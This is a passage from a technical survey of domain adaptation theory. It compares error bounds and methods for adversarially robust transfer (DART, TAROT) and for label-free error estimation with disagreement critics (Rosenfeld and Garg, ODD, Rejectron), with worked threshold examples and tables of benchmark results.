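
$$\mathrm{disc}^{\mathrm{adv}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\mathrm{adis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,h')-\mathrm{adis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,h')\big|.$$

A bound follows in the same three steps as the standard one. Take any classifier $g$ in the class. If the adversary makes $h$ err at a target point $z$, then either $g$ errs at $z$ too, or $h$ and $g$ disagree there. The discrepancy carries this attacked disagreement over to the source. There, wherever $h$ and $g$ disagree at a perturbed point, at least one of them is wrong about the original label. With the best choice of $g$,

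$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{T})\le R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{S})+\mathrm{disc}^{\mathrm{adv}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})+\min_{g\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_{\mathcal{U}}(g;\mathcal{S})+R_{\mathcal{U}}(g;\mathcal{T})\big].$$

Estimating the source risk requires labelled source data and an attack. The discrepancy can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, although finding the worst pair is hard. Estimating the last term requires target labels. Deng and colleagues state a version in which this term involves separate best classifiers for the two domains, and they add sampling terms for finite data.

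The threshold example from domain adaptation can serve as a common test for all these bounds. The source is on $[0,1]$, the target is on $[0.5,1.5]$, the true threshold is 0.3, and the threshold of $h$ is 0.2. If the adversary can move any input by up to 0.1, every attacked target input is still at least 0.4, so the adversarial target risk of $h$ is zero. Its adversarial source risk is 0.2, because $h$ errs between 0.2 and 0.3 and the adversary can also push inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 over the threshold. The discrepancy is 0.5, because the adversary can make thresholds at 0 and 0.4 disagree on half the source and nowhere on the target. Even the best classifier has an adversarial source risk of 0.2, since the classes touch. The bound is therefore $0.2+0.5+0.2=0.9$.

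#### Why pairs of classifiers are harder to control

Deng and colleagues' main theorem concerns the sampling terms, which depend on the Rademacher complexity of pairs of classifiers. Two linear classifiers agree at $x$ when the product of their scores, $(w^\top x)(w'^\top x)$, is positive. An adversary perturbs $x$ to make this product as small as possible, so the adversarial complexity measures how strongly the minimised products can correlate with random signs.

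For a single linear classifier, a symmetry argument shows that an attack cannot reduce the complexity. The attack subtracts $\gamma\|w\|_1$ from the correctly signed score. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ and reversing all the random signs turns this subtraction into an addition without changing any probabilities. Averaging the two cases cancels the penalty and leaves the complexity without an attack, and the best member of the class does at least as well as this average. For pairs of classifiers, the product is quadratic in the perturbation, so the cancellation isn't exact, and Deng and colleagues have to solve the minimisation before using the symmetry of the signs.

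They describe the adversarial complexity as always larger. The theorem shows that it is at least as large when training limits the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights for some $p$ between 1 and 2. For $p>2$ their lower bound subtracts something from the standard complexity, which leaves the order open. Their upper bound adds at most

$$cW^2\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\;\gamma d^{1/p^*}\big(\gamma d^{1/p^*}+\max_i\|x_i\|_{p^*}\big)$$

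to the standard complexity. Here $W$ is the limit on the weights, $c$ is an unspecified constant and $1/p+1/p^*=1$. With 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.1$, $W=1$ and 10,000 examples, this is about $0.09c$ for an $\ell_1$ limit but can reach $73c$ for a Euclidean one. The factor $\sqrt d$ remains even with an $\ell_1$ limit, whereas for single classifiers it disappears.

Deng and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to transfer because the complexity is larger. This can't be the whole reason, since the sampling terms vanish as the samples grow. If robustness is lost between two domains with plenty of data, the loss must come from the discrepancy or from the term that needs target labels.

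#### From adversarial source risk to standard target risk

A second result of Deng and colleagues is more optimistic. For linear classifiers and domains that share one labelling rule,

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)\le R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{S})+V.$$

To define $V$, consider the inputs at which the adversary can change $h$'s label. For each of them, choose freely whether to count it as an error, and leave the count at all other inputs as it is. Every choice gives some total error on the source, and $V$ is the smallest possible distance between such a total and the standard risk of $h$ on the target. (Their definition asks that the adversary succeed for every weight vector in the class. Read literally, that leaves only inputs whose coordinates are all at most $\gamma$ in size, but the argument works with the larger set for $h$ alone.)

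The adversary can cause an error at all of these inputs at once, so no choice gives a total above the adversarial source risk. The target risk is therefore at most the adversarial source risk plus the remaining distance $V$.

Suppose $h$ is wrong on 2 per cent of the source and unstable on another 8, so its adversarial source risk is 10 per cent. If its target risk is 7 per cent, some choice of perturbations may give a source risk of about 7 per cent, so $V$ is near zero and the bound is about 10. If its target risk is 30 per cent, the closest source risk that perturbations can give is 10, so $V$ is 20 and the bound is 30, which is just the target risk used to compute $V$. Deng and colleagues point out that a stronger adversary makes $V$ smaller, since it can change more labels. But it also raises the adversarial source risk, and when the target risk is high the two changes cancel exactly.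 Computing $V$ requires knowing the target risk, so the inequality can't be used to certify that a robust classifier will transfer well.

Their experimental results are also mixed. They trained networks on each of five collections of digit images and tested them on the other four, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy on the target in 10 of the 20 pairs, and the average over all pairs rose from 52.8 to 53.4 per cent. The whole gain came from networks trained on MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits, where the average rose from 31.4 to 40.2 per cent. For networks trained on the other four collections, the average fell from 58.1 to 56.7 per cent.

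Robustness tended to transfer worse than accuracy. A network trained adversarially on MNIST was 98.3 per cent accurate under attack on MNIST, but only 14.6 per cent accurate under attack on house numbers. In 13 of the 20 pairs, the change in accuracy under attack was worse than the change in clean accuracy. The exceptions include every network trained on house numbers, which did better under attack on three of the other collections than on its own. Some of these differences probably reflect how hard each collection is.

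### Attacking only the target

Attacking the source is not necessary, since the goal is robustness on the target. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, prove a bound that starts from the ordinary error on clean source data. With high probability, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{T})\le\hat R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\sup_{\tilde T}\Big[d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,\tilde T)+2\lambda(S,\tilde T)\Big]+\epsilon.$$

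Here $S$ is the source sample, and $\tilde T$ ranges over all versions of the target sample in which each input has moved within its perturbation set and kept its label. The bracket contains the divergence between the source and the perturbed target, and their ideal joint error $\lambda$. The margin $\epsilon$ shrinks with the sample size and depends on the larger of the VC dimension and the adversarial VC dimension. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs are enough to determine every term except $\lambda$.

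The published proof starts from the fact that the adversarial target risk is the largest standard risk over all perturbed targets. It then compares $h$ with an ideal classifier on the perturbed target and moves the comparison to the source. This gives half the divergence plus one ideal joint error, with the usual constants and a separate supremum for each term. To put both terms under one supremum, Wang and colleagues use the inequality $\sup a+\sup b\le2\sup(a+b)$, which doubles both constants.

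The doubling is avoidable. Apply the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to the source sample and one perturbed target sample at a time, which is legitimate because a sample is itself a distribution. Taking the supremum over $\tilde T$ afterwards gives

$$\hat R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;T)\le\hat R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\sup_{\tilde T}\Big[\tfrac12d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,\tilde T)+\lambda(S,\tilde T)\Big],$$

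where the left-hand side is the adversarial risk on the target sample. The only sampling step left is from this to the true adversarial risk, which the adversarial VC dimension controls. In the threshold example, the adversary can shift the whole target to $[0.6,1.6]$, so half the divergence is 0.6. The true rule is right on every perturbed target input, so the ideal joint error is zero. Apart from sampling error, the published bound is $0.1+1.2=1.3$, which is vacuous, and the shorter argument gives 0.7.

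#### From the bound to a training method

Computing $\lambda$ would require target labels and a separate search for the ideal classifier. Wang and colleagues replace it with the risks of $h$ itself, which can only be larger:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{T})\le3\hat R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\sup_{\tilde T}\Big[d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,\tilde T)+2\hat R_{\tilde T}(h)\Big]+\epsilon.$$

This bound is true but gives no information about the target risk, because the supremum on its right-hand side is at least twice the quantity being bounded, the adversarial risk of $h$ on the target sample. It can still guide the choice of what to minimise, and DART (Divergence Aware adveRsarial Training) follows it closely. DART minimises the source loss plus the worst case, over perturbed target inputs, of a weighted sum of a divergence penalty and the loss against pseudo-labels. The default penalty comes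 from DANN.

A network trained by ordinary domain adaptation supplies the first pseudo-labels. During training, Wang and colleagues regularly check the current network's standard accuracy and, if it has improved, use that network as the new labeller. The labeller inequality justifies the focus on standard accuracy. But they use a small labelled validation set from the target domain both for this check and to choose the training settings, so the method does rely on some target labels in these tests.

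#### Results on 46 pairs of domains

Wang and colleagues tested DART on 46 source-target pairs: 20 between digit datasets, 12 from OfficeHome (household and office objects), 12 from PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and 2 from VisDA (renderings and real images). The adversary could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The table shows average target accuracy (%) under AutoAttack. ARTUDA combines DANN with a loss similar to TRADES's, and SRoUDA alternates between adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target data and improving the labeller.

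| Method | Digits | OfficeHome | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 53.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the source only | 61.7 | 29.9 | 47.0 | 28.5 |
| ARTUDA | 70.3 | 37.1 | 58.1 | 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 68.8 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| TRADES on fixed target pseudo-labels | 69.4 | 40.6 | 71.1 | 69.1 |
| DART (version with perturbed source inputs, as in TRADES) | 74.4 | 41.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 |

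Some version of DART came first on 35 of the 46 pairs. DART beats the earlier robust adaptation methods by a wide margin on PACS and VisDA, but plain TRADES on pseudo-labels, a baseline the earlier work had not tried, achieves most of the same improvement. DART gains 5 points over that baseline on digits and 0.7 to 2.8 points elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method on three pairs. These figures are again accuracies under AutoAttack:

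| Method | House numbers to MNIST | Synthetic digits to MNIST-M | Photos to sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART (clean source) | 98.2 | 66.5 | 79.5 |
| Without the divergence penalty | 90.8 | 44.8 | 76.1 |
| Without the pseudo-label loss | 81.2 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| With fixed pseudo-labels | 85.1 | 55.5 | 75.4 |
| TRADES with DART's updated pseudo-labels | 96.6 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

Both parts of the objective matter, but so does the quality of the labels. From house numbers to MNIST, TRADES with fixed pseudo-labels reached 84.7 per cent. Updating the labels raised this to 96.6 per cent, and DART added another 1.6 points. Better labels thus account for 11.9 of the 13.5 points that DART gained over the fixed-label baseline.

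### Fixing the classifier under attack

DART's divergence covers every pair of classifiers and every perturbed target, whichever classifier is to be used. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, fix the classifier instead, as the margin disparity discrepancy does without attacks. Their starting point is the labeller inequality, which they prove for any labeller and apply on the target to $h^*$, the classifier with the smallest sum of clean source and target risk. On the source, the triangle inequality gives $\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,h^*)\le R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+R_{\mathcal{S}}(h^*)$. Adding the two inequalities and taking the worst labeller $g$ in place of the unknown $h^*$ yields, with $\mathcal{T}_g$ for the target relabelled by $g$,

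$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{T})\le R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\sup_{g\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{T}_g)-\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,g)\big]+\lambda.$$

Yang and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with a margin loss instead of the 0-1 loss on the right-hand side. They call the supremum the robust margin disparity discrepancy. It requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains, because the labels come from $g$.

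This bound differs from DART's in two main ways. The divergence depends on $h$, so the attack does not increase it when $h$ is stable on the target. Also, $\lambda$ is the ideal joint error on clean data, whereas DART uses the ideal joint error for the worst perturbed target. For the same loss, the clean version is never larger, because leaving every input unchanged is a permitted perturbation. Computing it still requires target labels. In the threshold example, $h$ is stable on the whole target, so the discrepancy is 0.2, as it was without an attack. The bound is $0.1+0.2+0=0.3$, the smallest of those considered here.

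The finite-sample version is weaker. Yang and colleagues first remove the attack, which adds $2\gamma L/\rho$ to the bound, where $\rho$ is the margin and $L$ limits how fast the network's scores change near any target input. They then relabel each input by swapping the score of class 1 with the score of the class that $g$ predicts, so that class 1 is always the right answer. The disagreement with $g$ is now an ordinary risk on data with a single label, so standard Rademacher bounds apply.

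The sampling terms from this last step shrink as the samples grow, but the amount added to the bound for removing the attack does not. If the adversary can change the scores at even a single target input by a total of more than $\rho/2$, that amount exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous.

#### Training and results

The method TAROT (Transferring Adversarially Robust Training) combines two losses. One is adversarial training on target inputs with pseudo-labels from a fixed teacher. The other, with weight $\alpha$, contains the source loss and the discrepancy. With $\alpha=0$ only the pseudo-labelling remains, so comparing the two shows what the terms taken from the bound contribute. Both start from a network that had already been trained for robustness on other images. Accuracies are in per cent, with AutoAttack as the attack:

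| Data and largest change | Clean, pseudo-labels only | Clean, TAROT | Attacked, pseudo-labels only | Attacked, TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 16/255 | 88.03 | 89.31 | 82.95 | 83.27 |
| OfficeHome, 16/255 | 66.00 | 68.29 | 44.38 | 46.80 |
| VisDA, 8/255 | 66.71 | 67.12 | 37.83 | 37.77 |
| DomainNet, 4/255 | 28.55 | 35.71 | 19.55 | 22.22 |

TAROT is clearly better on OfficeHome and on DomainNet, where the figures average 20 pairs from five domains. On Office-31 and VisDA, the differences under attack are too small to mean much. Earlier methods did worse, though SRoUDA's gap on OfficeHome is smaller than the printed average of 33.42 per cent suggests. That figure repeats the value for a single pair, and the twelve pairs actually average 42.5 per cent.

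Yang and colleagues also claim that TAROT learns robust features that hold across domains. On OfficeHome, with art as the source and real photographs as the target, accuracy under attack on the source was 19.41 per cent for the pseudo-labelling baseline and 64.24 per cent for TAROT. A large gain is expected there because TAROT trains on labelled source images and the baseline does not. Domains not used to train either method are a fairer test. Over the six such cases in the same experiment, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.2 to 29.8 per cent.

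Out-of-distribution generalisation means learning for domains that are absent from training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, analyses attacks in this setting. The learner has no target inputs, so it cannot estimate any of the divergences above, and any guarantee has to assume how far the new domain can be from the old ones.

Yang and colleagues describe TAROT as, to their knowledge, the first theoretically grounded algorithm for this problem, although DART already had a bound a year earlier. Their main comparisons do not include DART. The two papers also use different perturbation sizes, so we cannot tell from their results which method is better.

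### Do transfer and robust training interfere?

*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (November 2025) proposes a method also abbreviated DART, unrelated to that of Wang and colleagues. The paper's analysis uses an ideal target classifier as the labeller. In the labeller inequality, this would be the classifier with the lowest standard risk on the target. One can try to approximate this classifier with ordinary adaptation, then try to match its labels under attack with robust training, but finding it exactly still requires target labels.

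The paper also claims that transfer and robust training interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues' results support this for one simple combination, which attacks the source inputs during domain adaptation but not the target inputs. On VisDA, this lowered clean target accuracy from 73.0 to 57.2 per cent, and accuracy under attack was only 33.2 per cent. Adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target inputs, which separates the two tasks, reached 77.7 per cent on clean target inputs and 69.6 per cent under attack.

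But their own DART trains for both at once, and its clean accuracy was higher than that of undefended DANN on digits, PACS and VisDA. It was lower only on OfficeHome, by 1.4 points. DART had better pseudo-labels, so the two goals may still interfere somewhat, but these results show that joint training need not reduce accuracy overall.

### Does a smaller bound explain the gains?

The bounds compare as follows:

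| Bound | Source risk | Divergence | Term beyond the learner's control | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | Standard, relative to the best clean classifier | Clean against attacked data, all pairs | Risk of the best classifier for attacked data, and the trade-off | Not part of the four-term bound |
| Deng and colleagues | Adversarial | Attacked source against attacked target, all pairs | Errors and disagreement of the best classifiers, needs target labels | Yes, from the adversarial complexity of pairs |
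| Wang and colleagues | Standard | Clean source against the worst perturbed target, all pairs | Worst-case ideal joint error, needs target labels | Yes, from the VC and adversarial VC dimensions |
| Yang and colleagues | Standard, with a margin | Clean source against attacked target, $h$ fixed | Clean ideal joint error, needs target labels | Yes, but one term does not shrink with more data |

If smaller bounds caused the gains, lowering the terms of a bound should also lower the adversarial risk. The experiments above don't test this, because they compare accuracies rather than values of the bounds. They do show that the penalties help. Removing the divergence penalty from DART lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 21.7 points on the three pairs, and the terms that TAROT adds to pseudo-labelling raised average accuracy under attack by up to 2.7 points.

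But a penalty can help for reasons largely unrelated to the bound. DANN's domain classifier only approximates the divergence, and DART also works with other penalties. In adapting from photos to sketches, two alternatives that match simple statistics of the features reached up to 76.6 and 80.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.5 for the best version with DANN. Yang and colleagues also vary the weight on the terms from their bound from 0.05 on Office-31 to 1 on DomainNet, although the source risk and the discrepancy always have full weight in the bound.

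The bounds also seem vacuous for networks like these. On one Office-31 task without adaptation, the discrepancy of Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached its maximum of 1. An attack on the target can only increase the disagreement with a labeller, so TAROT's discrepancy for the same features, measured in the same way, would also be 1. Training the features lowers the discrepancy but may raise the ideal joint error.

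The benchmarks would allow a direct test of the bound, because their target labels are only hidden during training. One could train many networks, varying the weight on the divergence penalty, then use the hidden labels to estimate every term of the bound and check whether the adversarial risk rises and falls with the total. Until someone does this, the measured gains are evidence for the training objectives, and the bounds are best read as the reasoning that led to those objectives.

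## Can disagreement yield an error bound that can be computed?

Disagreement can yield a computable error bound if an assumption replaces the ideal joint error, the term in the adaptation bounds that needs target labels. Computing the bound then requires finding the classifier whose disagreement with $h$ rises most from source to target, and relabelling turns this search into ordinary training. The resulting bounds are informative for real networks, but unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption.

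### Training a classifier to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg call the second classifier the critic. Its disagreement discrepancy with $h$ is

$$\Delta(h,c)=\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,c)-\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,c).$$

Suppose there are two labels. Give every source input the label $h(x)$ and every target input the opposite label, and let the two domains count equally. A critic $c$ then errs on a source input when it disagrees with $h$, and on a target input when it agrees with $h$. The sum of its two error rates is

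$$\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,c)+\big(1-\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,c)\big)=1-\Delta(h,c),$$

so the critic with the smallest total error has the largest discrepancy.

In the threshold example, the source is uniform on $[0,1]$, the target is uniform on $[0.5,1.5]$, and $h$ answers "positive" from 0.2 upwards. On the relabelled data, source inputs are "positive" from 0.2 upwards and all target inputs are "negative". The errors of four critics are:

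| Threshold of the critic | Source error | Target error | Total | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best critic has its threshold at 1.5 and a discrepancy of 0.2, as found earlier by comparing disagreements directly.

The table also shows how the search can fail. If training starts at $h$ and moves the threshold in small steps, it stops at 0.2 with a discrepancy of 0, because the total error rises in both directions. An incomplete search makes the discrepancy, and any bound that uses it, too small. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

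### Abstaining where classifiers disagree

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of relabelling against an adversary who may replace test inputs with anything. A classifier that must always answer has no protection, because the adversary can find one input it misclassifies and fill the test set with copies. The classifier in the paper may abstain, and the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where it should abstain.

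The algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled training examples, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for the critic with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs on which the critic disagrees with $h$, leaving out those already rejected, minus $n+1$ times the share of training inputs on which it disagrees.
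3. If the highest score is at most $\varepsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it abstains wherever this critic and $h$ differ, and returns to step 2.

Step 2 is a training problem. The learner includes each training input $n+1$ times with the label $h(x)$ and each remaining test input once with the opposite label, then minimises the total error. Disagreeing with $h$ on one training input raises the critic's error by $(n+1)/n$, more than disagreeing on the whole test set could lower it. The chosen critic therefore agrees with $h$ on every training input.

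The guarantee assumes two labels and a true rule that belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$. Let

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final classifier gives wrong answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the test inputs and abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the original test inputs, before the adversary changed any. For lines in the plane, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 9.3 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm.

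The error bound holds because the true rule is itself a possible critic. Both $h$ and the true rule fit all the training examples, so they agree on those examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs it still answers, the true rule would score above $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm would not have stopped. The argument requires no assumption about where the test inputs come from.

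The bound on abstentions uses the fact that Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so Rejectron runs for at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and a limited number of classifiers define the rejected region. A region this simple that contains none of the $n$ training inputs is unlikely to contain many fresh inputs from the same distribution.

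#### The cost in abstentions

Abstentions on the altered test set can exceed this limit, reaching $\varepsilon^*$ plus the share of inputs that the adversary changed. In the example, an adversary who changes 30 per cent of the inputs could raise the abstention rate to about 39 per cent. For a natural shift, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the abstention rate on the target by the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the domains. If the domains do not overlap, this bound allows the classifier to abstain on every input.

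How much Rejectron abstains depends on the class. Suppose the true rule is "positive from 0.3 upwards", with the same source and target as before. If the class contains only thresholds, a large source sample determines the threshold almost exactly. All remaining candidates then agree on the target, and Rejectron answers everywhere. If the class contains intervals, the rules "positive from 0.3 to 1" and "positive from 0.3 to 1.5" both fit the source, which has no inputs above 1. They differ on the target above 1, so Rejectron abstains on half of the target.

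Rejectron also needs more data than ordinary learning. Its error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, while ordinary learning achieves order $d/n$ when some member of the class is always right. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on order $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. If even the best classifier in the class errs on up to 2 per cent of both domains, no learner can guarantee that errors on the target and abstentions on the source are both below 5 per cent.

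The experiments used 56,000 training images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test set, half the images were capitals. In another, half were copies of eight images that a classifier had got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. A single-round method, which abstains on inputs that a second classifier can easily identify as test data, gave few errors and few abstentions on ordinary letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain from training data alone, had an error rate of 0.81 per cent on the set with capitals but failed on the copied mistakes. The results support looking at the test inputs before deciding when to abstain, but the experiments did not run the full algorithm, so they provide little evidence about it.

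### A bound without abstentions

Rejectron's guarantee depends on the true rule being one of the possible critics. Rosenfeld and Garg drop this requirement and assume only that some critic they can find is at least as bad for $h$ as the true rule is. They start from an identity. If the same rule $y^*$ labels both domains, then

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)=R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\Delta(h,y^*),$$

because disagreement with the true rule is risk. The last term is unknown, so they replace $y^*$ with the trained critic $c$ and assume that

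$$\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,c).$$

This condition is what makes the bound "almost" provable. Under it, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)\le\hat R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\hat\Delta(h,c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of held-out source and target inputs, and the hats mark averages over them. Every term on the right can be computed without target labels. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is about 3.4 percentage points. Some of the shifts in their tests had only 68 target inputs, which raises it to at least 18 points.

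In the threshold example, the critic at 1.5 gives a bound of $0.1+0.2=0.3$, ignoring sampling error. If the true threshold is 0.3, the true rule has a discrepancy of $-0.1$, so the condition holds and the target risk is 0. If inputs above 1 are truly "negative", the true rule has a discrepancy of 0.4. The condition then fails, and the bound of 0.3 is below the target risk of 0.5, even though the available data are the same as in the first case.

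Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, but people can judge whether the condition is plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that training selects the critic specifically to make $h$ appear inaccurate, whereas nobody chose the true labels with $h$ in mind. They also cite evidence that simple functions of a trained network's features can often classify shifted data well. If every simple rule that fits the source would give $h$ a low target error, they think it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated.

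The critics are linear functions of either the network's internal features or its output scores. The network has far fewer output scores than features, so using the scores restricts the search and usually gives a smaller bound. However, it also makes the true rule more likely to have a larger discrepancy than any critic.

#### A loss for disagreement

With more than two labels, there is no single opposite label on which to train the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore introduce a disagreement loss. If $s_j$ is the critic's score for label $j$, $K$ is the number of labels and $y=h(x)$, the loss is

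$$\ell_{\mathrm{dis}}=\log_2\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne y}s_j\Big)\Big).$$

When the critic agrees with $h$, $s_y$ is the highest score and so at least the average of the others, which makes the loss at least 1. The loss is therefore never below the 0-1 loss for agreement. It is also convex in the scores, unlike the losses in some earlier work. Training the critic minimises the sum of this loss on the target data and cross-entropy on the source data, with $h$'s predictions as the labels for both. In the paper's tests, this loss produced larger discrepancies than two earlier losses.

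#### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with several training methods and $\delta=0.01$. The table compares it with two earlier estimates, ATC and COT, which use the network's confidence. "Gap" is the average distance between the predicted and true error in percentage points, and "held" is the percentage of cases in which the true error did not exceed the prediction. The last two columns cover networks trained with domain-adversarial methods such as DANN.

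| Method | Gap, other training | Held, other training | Gap, domain-adversarial | Held, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6 | 8.1 | 18.3 |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100.0 | 19.2 | 100.0 |
| Critic on output scores | 15.0 | 98.9 | 9.4 | 75.0 |
| Critic on output scores, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 41.7 |

An estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low would hold about half the time, so ATC and COT are too optimistic. The bound from the critic on output scores is less precise but holds much more often, at least for networks without domain-adversarial training. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adjusting the earlier estimates to hold more often. These still held less often than desired on new datasets, and their average gaps were larger than the critic-based bound's.

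They had expected the failures with domain-adversarial training. Labelling an input "target" wherever a critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ disagrees with $h$, and "source" elsewhere, identifies the domain with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$. Training the features to make the domains indistinguishable therefore lowers the discrepancy, whether or not it lowers the target error. In the earlier example, where the feature extractor matched each source class with the wrong target class, every critic on those features has a discrepancy of 0. The source risk is also 0, so the bound is 0, but the target risk is 1.

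### Where the domains overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) try to tighten this bound. They observe that the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with $h$ on inputs that are common in both domains. They argue that this conflict can make the critic disagree more than necessary and the bound too pessimistic.

Mishra and Liu's overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, ODD, counts disagreement only outside the overlap. Using it in the bound requires the further assumption that, inside the overlap, $h$ disagrees with the true rule no more often under the target distribution than under the source. This is plausible because $h$ has seen many similar labelled examples there. They estimate the overlap by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. They then multiply the disagreement loss at each target input by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target, and leave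 the source loss unchanged.

They compared the two methods on nearly the same image datasets and a set of online comments:

| Critic and training | Gap, Rosenfeld and Garg | Gap, ODD | Held, Rosenfeld and Garg (%) | Held, ODD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores, other training | 15.25 | 11.90 | 98.9 | 93.4 |
| Features, other training | 28.41 | 25.38 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Output scores, domain-adversarial | 8.81 | 7.39 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
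| Features, domain-adversarial | 18.86 | 16.57 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

ODD reduces the average gap by 1.4 to 3.4 points but makes the bound less reliable. With output scores and no domain-adversarial training, failures rise from 1.1 to 6.6 per cent, although $\delta=0.01$ would allow only 1 per cent if the assumptions held. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

Another likely cause is a mismatch between ODD and the loss used to find the critic. They state that minimising this loss still maximises ODD, but it does not in the threshold example. Both domains are equally common in the overlap, $[0.5,1]$, so a perfect domain classifier gives target inputs there a weight of 1/2 and those above 1 a weight of 1. With the 0-1 loss, a critic at 1.5 has a total loss of 0.8, all from the source. A critic identical to $h$ has a total loss of $\frac12\cdot0.5+0.5=0.75$,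 so training selects it and the resulting discrepancy is 0. The true maximum of ODD is $0.5-0.3=0.2$, which the critic at 1.5 achieves.

The bound therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.1. This is an improvement if the true threshold is 0.3, since the target risk is then 0. But if inputs between 1 and 1.15 are truly "negative", the target risk is 0.15, so the original bound of 0.3 holds and the new one fails, even though the assumption about the overlap is true. The new bound is tighter partly because the search for bad cases is less thorough.

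### Losses that miss the worst critic

The search can also fail because of the disagreement loss itself. A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if minimising it also optimises the true objective, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is not Bayes consistent when there are more than two labels, so minimising it may not maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The proof also covers a loss that Ginsberg and colleagues use to detect harmful shifts.

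An example with ten labels and two inputs, $a$ and $b$, shows the problem. The source produces $a$ 90 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise, while the target produces only $a$. The best critic disagrees with $h$ at $a$ and agrees at $b$, so its disagreement rate is $1$ on the target and $0.9$ on the source, and the discrepancy is $1-0.9=0.1$.

At $a$, training minimises 0.9 times the cross-entropy plus the disagreement loss (with natural logarithms in both, as in the proof). If all ten scores are equal, the critic gives $h$'s label a probability of only 10 per cent, so a small increase in that label's score relative to the others reduces the weighted cross-entropy at a rate of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ but increases the disagreement loss at a rate of only 0.5. Training therefore raises the score until $h$'s label has a probability of about 21 per cent and each other label about 9 per cent. The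 critic then agrees with $h$ at both inputs, and its discrepancy is 0. With ten labels, this happens whenever an input's probability under the source is between about 0.56 and 1 times its probability under the target.

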